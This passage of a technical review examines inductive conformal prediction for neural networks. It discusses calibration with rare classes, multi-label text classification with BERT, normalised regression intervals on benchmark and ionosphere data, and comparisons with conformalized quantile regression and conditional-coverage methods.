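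The difficulty is that there are too few examples of pancreatitis. A random calibration set of 299 would include about four patients with the disease, so its p-value could not fall below 1/5, and every patient's prediction set at the 95% level would include it. Excluding pancreatitis requires at least 19 calibration patients with the disease at the 95% level and at least 99 at the 99% level, and the whole training set has fewer than 99.

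Choosing 19 calibration patients from each of the nine groups would avoid this at the 95% level. It would require only 171 patients, fewer than the study used, and would leave 46 patients with pancreatitis for training. But with only 19 calibration patients, the error rate for a disease has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and it would exceed 14.6% in one calibration set out of 20. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues warn of this problem when users calibrate separately for different regions of the input data, because even a large data set may then provide few examples for each region.

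### Later work with deep networks

Papadopoulos later used ICP with much larger networks, mainly to classify text. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a 2020 predictor by Maltoudoglou, Papadopoulos and others that predicts whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. The predictor builds on BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of general text before users train it for a specific task.

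*Well-calibrated Confidence Measures for Multi-label Text Classification* (Maltoudoglou, Paisios and colleagues, including Papadopoulos, 2023) covers documents that can have several topics at once and treats each combination of topics as one label. The Reuters news collection has 90 topics and up to 15 per document, which allows about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations, far too many to test one by one.

The nonconformity score is the distance between the network's outputs and a list of ones and zeros that marks the topics in a combination. The best-fitting combination contains every topic with an output above 0.5. Starting from it, the algorithm adds or removes topics one at a time, beginning with those whose outputs are closest to 0.5, until the score passes the cut-off. If this takes t changes, any other combination that differs from the best one in t or more topics must also score above the cut-off,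 so the algorithm can skip it without affecting the guarantee. In one test with BERT, it had to examine about two million combinations across all 3,019 Reuters test documents, instead of 1.7 × 10²⁰.

This distance ignores correlations between topics, although some topics often occur together. A 2024 paper by Katsios and Papadopoulos, listed in the documentation of the software package mulaconf, instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for these correlations.

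As in the earlier experiments, ICP had little effect on accuracy. With 999 calibration documents, BERT predicted the exact combination of labels for 86.6% of the Reuters documents, compared with 87.2% without ICP. On Czech news articles, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 59.3% with ICP. On abstracts of computer science papers, with 4,999 calibration examples, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 40.3%.

Set size depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. At the 95% level, the Reuters sets contained an average of 2.93 combinations. The sets for the abstracts contained 76 even at the 80% level. Seventy-six is a tiny fraction of the 1.2 billion possible combinations, but still a long list for a person to check.

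Error rates on the abstracts sometimes rose slightly above the chosen limit. The small test set may be the cause, since using only 1,000 abstracts by itself gives the measured error rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at the 80% level. Maltoudoglou and colleagues suggest that the calibration set may become less suitable when there are so many possible label combinations, but this is less likely because the validity proof does not depend on the number of labels.

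## Prediction intervals for regression networks

ICP can't try every real number as a label, so regression networks need a shortcut. Papadopoulos and Haralambous adapted the method to these networks in *Neural Networks Regression Inductive Conformal Predictor* (2010). The details come from their 2011 journal article, *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks*, which they reposted in 2023.

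### From sorted errors to an interval

The simplest nonconformity score is the network's error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y the label. When the candidate label changes, the prediction and the calibration scores stay the same. The p-value can therefore change only where the candidate's score equals a calibration score, which leaves a short calculation:

1. Compute the network's error on each of the q calibration examples.
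2. Sort the errors from largest to smallest.
3. Calculate s = ⌊δ(q + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Return the interval from ŷ − e to ŷ + e, where e is the s-th largest error.

If a label is farther from ŷ than e, fewer than s calibration errors are at least as large as its score. Including the new example brings the count to at most s, so the p-value is at most s/(q + 1) ≤ δ and the interval excludes the label. If a label is closer to ŷ than e, the count is at least s + 1, so the p-value is above δ and the interval includes it.

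With 99 calibration examples, s is 5 at the 95% level and 1 at the 99% level. The largest calibration error therefore sets the width of every 99% interval, and it can vary a lot from one calibration set to the next.

At a given level, all these intervals have the same width, even if some cases are much harder to predict than others. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, illustrate the problem with two groups whose label noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Intervals at the 80% level cover 80% of the labels overall, but all of the first group and only 60% of the second.

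### Wider intervals for harder cases

Papadopoulos and Haralambous therefore divide each error by an estimate of how large it was likely to be. After training the first network, they compute its errors on the proper training set and train a second network to predict the logarithm of those errors. If μ is the second network's output for an example, the normalised score is:

|y − ŷ| / (exp(μ) + β), with β ≥ 0

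Calibration works as before. If t is the s-th largest normalised score, the interval contains every label whose score is at most t, so its half-width is t × (exp(μ) + β), where exp(μ) is the predicted error. If t is 2.5 and β is 0.5, an example with a predicted error of 1 gets a half-width of 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, and one with a predicted error of 4 gets 2.5 × 4.5 = 11.25.

The logarithm ensures that the predicted error is positive. The second network is linear so that it captures the main differences in difficulty and ignores small ones that are mostly noise. It also trains quickly. The validity proof still applies because both networks learn only from the proper training set.

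The constant β controls how strongly the width depends on μ. In the example, the harder case has a predicted error four times as large but an interval only three times as wide. With β = 0 the interval would be four times as wide, and with a very large β all the intervals would have nearly the same width.

Normalised measures were in use before they were applied to networks. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014, a repost of a 2011 article) traces a first normalised measure to the 2002 paper on ridge regression, as does *A Review of Nonconformity Measures for Conformal Prediction in Regression* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2023). The nearest-neighbour article explains the reasoning behind normalisation. If two predictions have the same error, the example that the method should have predicted more accurately is the stranger one.

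Nearest-neighbour regression predicts a label by averaging those of the most similar training examples. Such a prediction may be poor if the neighbours are far away or their labels vary widely, and Papadopoulos and colleagues measure both. They divide each quantity by its median over the training examples, so a value of 1 means typical difficulty on any data set. An added constant of 0.5 therefore has a similar effect across data sets. The network measure is not scaled this way, and its β is in the units of the label.

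### Results on four benchmarks

Papadopoulos and Haralambous tested the two measures on four public data sets. They repeated the cross-validation ten times with different random splits.

| | Boston Housing | Abalone | Computer Activity | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict house prices, in thousands of dollars | Predict the age of shellfish | Predict the share of time processors run user programs | Predict the share of customers turned away in a simulation |
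| Examples | 506 | 4,177 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Range of labels | 45 | 28 | 99 | 0.48 |
| Parts in each cross-validation | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Calibration examples | 99 | 299 | 399 | 399 |
| Hidden units | 7 | 8 | 17 | 13 |

Holding back the calibration examples from training raised the network's root-mean-square error by 6% on Boston Housing, 5% on Computer Activity and less than 1% on the other two data sets.

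Error rates were close to δ for both measures on all four data sets. They ranged from 9.86% to 10.26% at the 90% confidence level, from 4.66% to 5.43% at the 95% level and from 0.85% to 1.13% at the 99% level. These results confirm that the procedure works as intended, but they do not test the i.i.d. assumption, because a random split makes every order of the examples equally likely, whatever process produced them.

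The next table gives the median widths.

| Data set | Confidence level | Plain error | Normalised, β = 0 | Normalised, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 95% | 17.18 | 16.82 | 16.13 |
| | 99% | 39.32 | 35.81 | 32.19 |
| Abalone | 95% | 9.08 | 7.31 | 7.41 |
| | 99% | 14.97 | 12.69 | 12.47 |
| Computer Activity | 95% | 12.34 | 11.01 | 10.97 |
| | 99% | 19.86 | 17.94 | 17.28 |
| Bank | 95% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
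| | 99% | 0.137 | 0.078 | 0.136 |

Normalisation with β = 0 narrowed the median interval by 43% on Bank, by 15% to 20% on Abalone and by about 10% on Computer Activity. Papadopoulos and Haralambous describe the intervals as "quite tight", which is fair for Computer Activity and Bank. On Boston Housing, however, the plain 99% interval spans 87% of the range of prices in the data, so it is of little use for estimating a house's price. Papadopoulos and Haralambous attribute this width partly to the small calibration set. At the 95% level, the interval spans 38% of the range.

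The gain from normalisation on Boston Housing also depends on how the interval widths are averaged. Besides medians, Papadopoulos and Haralambous report interdecile means, which leave out extreme widths. At the 99% confidence level, normalisation with β = 0 raised the interdecile mean slightly, from 38.68 to 39.91, while β = 0.5 lowered it to 34.94.

On the Bank data set, β = 0.5 removed nearly all the gain because it was larger than the range of the labels. The predicted errors were tiny by comparison, so every interval had almost the same width. Papadopoulos and Haralambous used the same two values of β on every data set to show that the improvement does not depend on fine-tuning, but the Bank result shows that β must at least suit the scale of the labels. Dividing the labels by their typical size beforehand, or scaling the predicted errors by their median as in the nearest-neighbour work,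 would solve most of the problem.

They chose the number of hidden units by cross-validation on the same data sets, but with different random splits. This probably makes the reported intervals slightly too narrow, because examples that later served as test cases influenced the choice. It should not affect the error rates, because the choice depended on all examples alike and so gave the calibration examples no advantage over the test examples.

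### Electrons in the ionosphere

The main application concerns the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons and delays satellite signals. The delay depends on the total electron content, the number of electrons along the signal's path. Navigation and radar systems can correct for this delay, and can use a prediction interval to estimate how large it might plausibly be.

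Papadopoulos and Haralambous had just over 60,000 measurements from 1998 to 2009, with values between 0 and 110 units of 10¹⁶ electrons per square metre. The network's inputs were the hour, the day of the year and a smoothed monthly sunspot number, which represents solar activity. They split the data at random into two halves, used each half once for testing, and repeated this ten times. Each calibration set had 999 examples.

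The network's typical error was 5.5 units. Normalisation with β = 0 reduced the median width of the 99% intervals from 38.17 to 25.91 units, and that of the 95% intervals from 21.88 to 16.24. Error rates stayed within 0.3 percentage points of their targets. On the days that Papadopoulos and Haralambous plot, the normalised intervals are wide at noon and in years of high solar activity, when electron content varies most, and much narrower at night and in quiet years. Some intervals extend below zero, although electron content cannot be negative. Cutting them off at zero would have narrowed them without adding errors, but the researchers left them unchanged to evaluate the method's raw output.

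Because the data were split at random, this experiment shows only that the method can fill in missing values within a known period. There were about 15 measurements a day on average, so a typical test measurement had around seven others from the same day in the training half. The network is too small to memorise individual days, but its training and calibration data covered every phase of solar activity found in the test data. Forecasting is harder because future conditions may differ from those in the calibration set.

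Papadopoulos and Haralambous chose this design to evaluate the method over the whole range of sunspot numbers, which rise and fall in a cycle of about 11 years. This was sensible because the data cover only about one cycle, and a split by date would have left some conditions out of the training set. But users of a navigation system need forecasts, which may involve conditions absent from the training data. If the calibration data came from quiet years and the predictions were for active ones, the plain intervals would probably miss the true value too often. The normalised intervals would widen if the second network extrapolated correctly from the sunspot number, but it might not. A forecaster would also have to predict the sunspot number itself. Calibrating on earlier years and testing on later ones would have measured these effects. The study also omits the effect of increased geomagnetic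 activity, which Papadopoulos and Haralambous planned to investigate later.

### Do training errors mislead the second network?

The second network learns from the first network's errors on the examples the first was trained on, which are usually smaller than its errors on new ones. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, object that this makes the predicted errors too small. A large modern network may fit its training data almost perfectly, in which case its training errors are a poor guide to where it will fail on new data. Calibration restores overall coverage by raising the threshold, but the interval widths may no longer reflect how hard each example is to predict.

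If β = 0, training errors that are too small by the same factor everywhere don't change the intervals. Halving every predicted error doubles every normalised score and therefore the threshold, which cancels the effect. With a positive β, uniform shrinkage makes the interval widths more similar. In the earlier example, where β = 0.5, predicted errors of 1 and 4 gave widths in a ratio of 1 to 3. If overfitting reduced those errors to 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio would be 0.6 to 0.9, or 1 to 1.5. The most serious case is uneven shrinkage, in which the network fits some hard examples as closely as easy ones.

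The 2011 experiments were partly protected against overfitting because the networks were small and Papadopoulos and Haralambous stopped training when the error on a separate validation set no longer improved. The ionosphere network had about 92 parameters and about 26,000 training examples, so its training errors should have been close to its errors on new data. The Boston Housing network had about 106 parameters but only about 320 training examples, which makes overfitting much more likely.

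The gain from normalisation at the 95% level was smallest on Boston Housing, at 6% with the better value of β. The nearest-neighbour measures do not use training errors. On the same data, the one that adds both signs of difficulty reduced the median width by 24%, from 19.44 to 14.72. This suggests that some houses were harder to price than others and that the second network largely failed to identify them. The comparison is indirect, since a nearest-neighbour method and a network make different errors. The second network could also have done poorly because it had few examples, even if the first did not overfit.

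### Quantile regression as a rival

Romano and colleagues avoid the second network by training a single network to predict both ends of the interval. For a 90% interval, it estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values below which 5% and 95% of the labels should fall for a given input. The training loss penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 95% quantile, a label above the estimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as one the same distance below it, which pushes the estimate up until only about 5% of labels exceed it.

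Such estimates can be wrong, so Romano and colleagues calibrate them. The nonconformity score is how far a label lies outside the estimated interval, and is negative for labels inside it. If the estimated interval runs from 10 to 20, a label of 22 scores 2, and a label of 14 scores −4, because it is 4 away from the nearer end. They then move both ends outward by the s-th largest calibration score, which gives the interval the usual guarantee. If that score is 1.5, the interval becomes 8.5 to 21.5, and if it is negative, the interval shrinks.

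They compared the methods on 11 data sets with 20 random splits each, at the 90% level. All three network methods covered close to 90% of the labels. The average widths, relative to the typical size of the labels, were 2.16 for the plain error, 1.81 for the normalised error and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression. The quantile method was better than the other two on ten of the 11 data sets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that conformalized quantile regression also usually gives narrower intervals than another method based on quantiles.

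This is good evidence for the quantile approach, though it does not test the 2011 measure exactly. Romano and colleagues used a full network instead of a linear one, predicted the errors rather than their logarithms, and fixed the added constant at 1. They also tuned the quantile method's target quantiles by cross-validation to shorten its intervals, which gave it an advantage over the normalised method. Normalisation is still more practical in one respect, because the same two networks provide intervals at every confidence level, whereas a quantile network learns the ends for one level.

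Papadopoulos and Haralambous compared the plain and normalised nonconformity measures on identical data, and Romano and colleagues added a third. Kato and colleagues therefore go too far in their 2023 review when they write that there were no direct comparisons between nonconformity measures for regression, so nobody could fully assess the value of normalisation. They are right that Papadopoulos and Haralambous did not tune β. They also cite 2014 work on random forests by Johansson and others, who did tune it and found that all reasonably small values gave similar interval widths.

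In *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2024) compared measures using 100 to 1,000 examples and found that none was always best. On simulated data with uneven noise, normalisation reduced the average width of a network's 99% intervals from 9.58 to 7.23. At the 95% level it raised the average from 5.65 to 15.15, because a few runs produced extremely wide intervals. In the worst setting, with 100 examples, the average was 110, but it fell to 5.1 after they removed the 11% of runs with extreme results. They attribute the extreme results to poor predictions of the errors when data are scarce, and advise repeating the experiment if possible.

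Their version lacked the two safeguards that Papadopoulos and Haralambous used, a linear second network and a β to stop the predicted error from approaching zero. A calibration example with a predicted error close to zero can get a huge normalised score, which widens every interval. The results therefore support using a positive β on small data sets. They also show a drawback of the 2011 article's medians and interdecile means, which hide rare but extremely wide intervals.

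In the same study, the quantile method gave the narrowest 90% intervals on simulated data with irregular noise and outliers (2.58, against 3.43 for the plain network). When the noise was uniform, its intervals were about twice as wide as the plain network's (2.19 against 1.03). Kato and colleagues used decision trees for the quantiles, so these differences reflect the model as well as the nonconformity measure.

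### Coverage at each input

Normalisation makes the interval's width depend on the input, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all inputs. No method can guarantee informative intervals with the right coverage at every input unless it makes further assumptions about the data.

Dewolf and colleagues show that normalisation can give the right coverage at every input when each label equals a trend plus noise, and the noise has the same shape everywhere but a different scale at each input. If the first network predicts the trend correctly and the second predicts the scale up to a constant factor, the normalised scores have the same distribution at every input, so one threshold works for all of them. This fails when the shape of the noise changes between inputs. Two inputs may have the same typical error, but if one of them occasionally produces very large errors, intervals of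 equal width will miss its label more often.

A positive β also disturbs this balance, and Dewolf and colleagues warn of a strong bias if β is large compared with the noise. In the earlier example, the half-widths of 3.75 and 11.25 are 3.75 and 2.8 times the predicted errors of 1 and 4. If those predictions are right, the easy case gets more coverage than the hard one. β therefore protects against extreme intervals but somewhat reduces coverage where the noise is greatest.

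In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) measured how a poor scale estimate affects coverage. In their simulation the trend was known exactly, and they mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the correct scale. Overall coverage held at every noise level, but coverage on the worst-covered tenth of inputs fell from 90% with the correct scale to 84%, 75% and finally 59%, when the estimate was pure noise.

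The ionosphere results may hide similar differences, because Papadopoulos and Haralambous do not report separate error rates for noon and night or for active and quiet years, although their data would have allowed it. Their plots show that the interval widths change in the right direction, but not whether they change by the right amount.

Plassier and colleagues propose a remedy that also avoids using misleading training errors. They divide the calibration set in two and use the first part to estimate, for each input, the score that only a share δ of labels should exceed. They use this estimate to adjust the scores, then calibrate on the second part. The method estimates the quantile that determines coverage, whereas the second network of 2011 predicts a typical error. Splitting the set leaves fewer examples for the final calibration. On all the real data sets tested, which had several outputs,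 the adjustment brought coverage in the worst-covered regions closer to the target. It made the median prediction region smaller but the average one larger, because the hardest cases received much larger regions.
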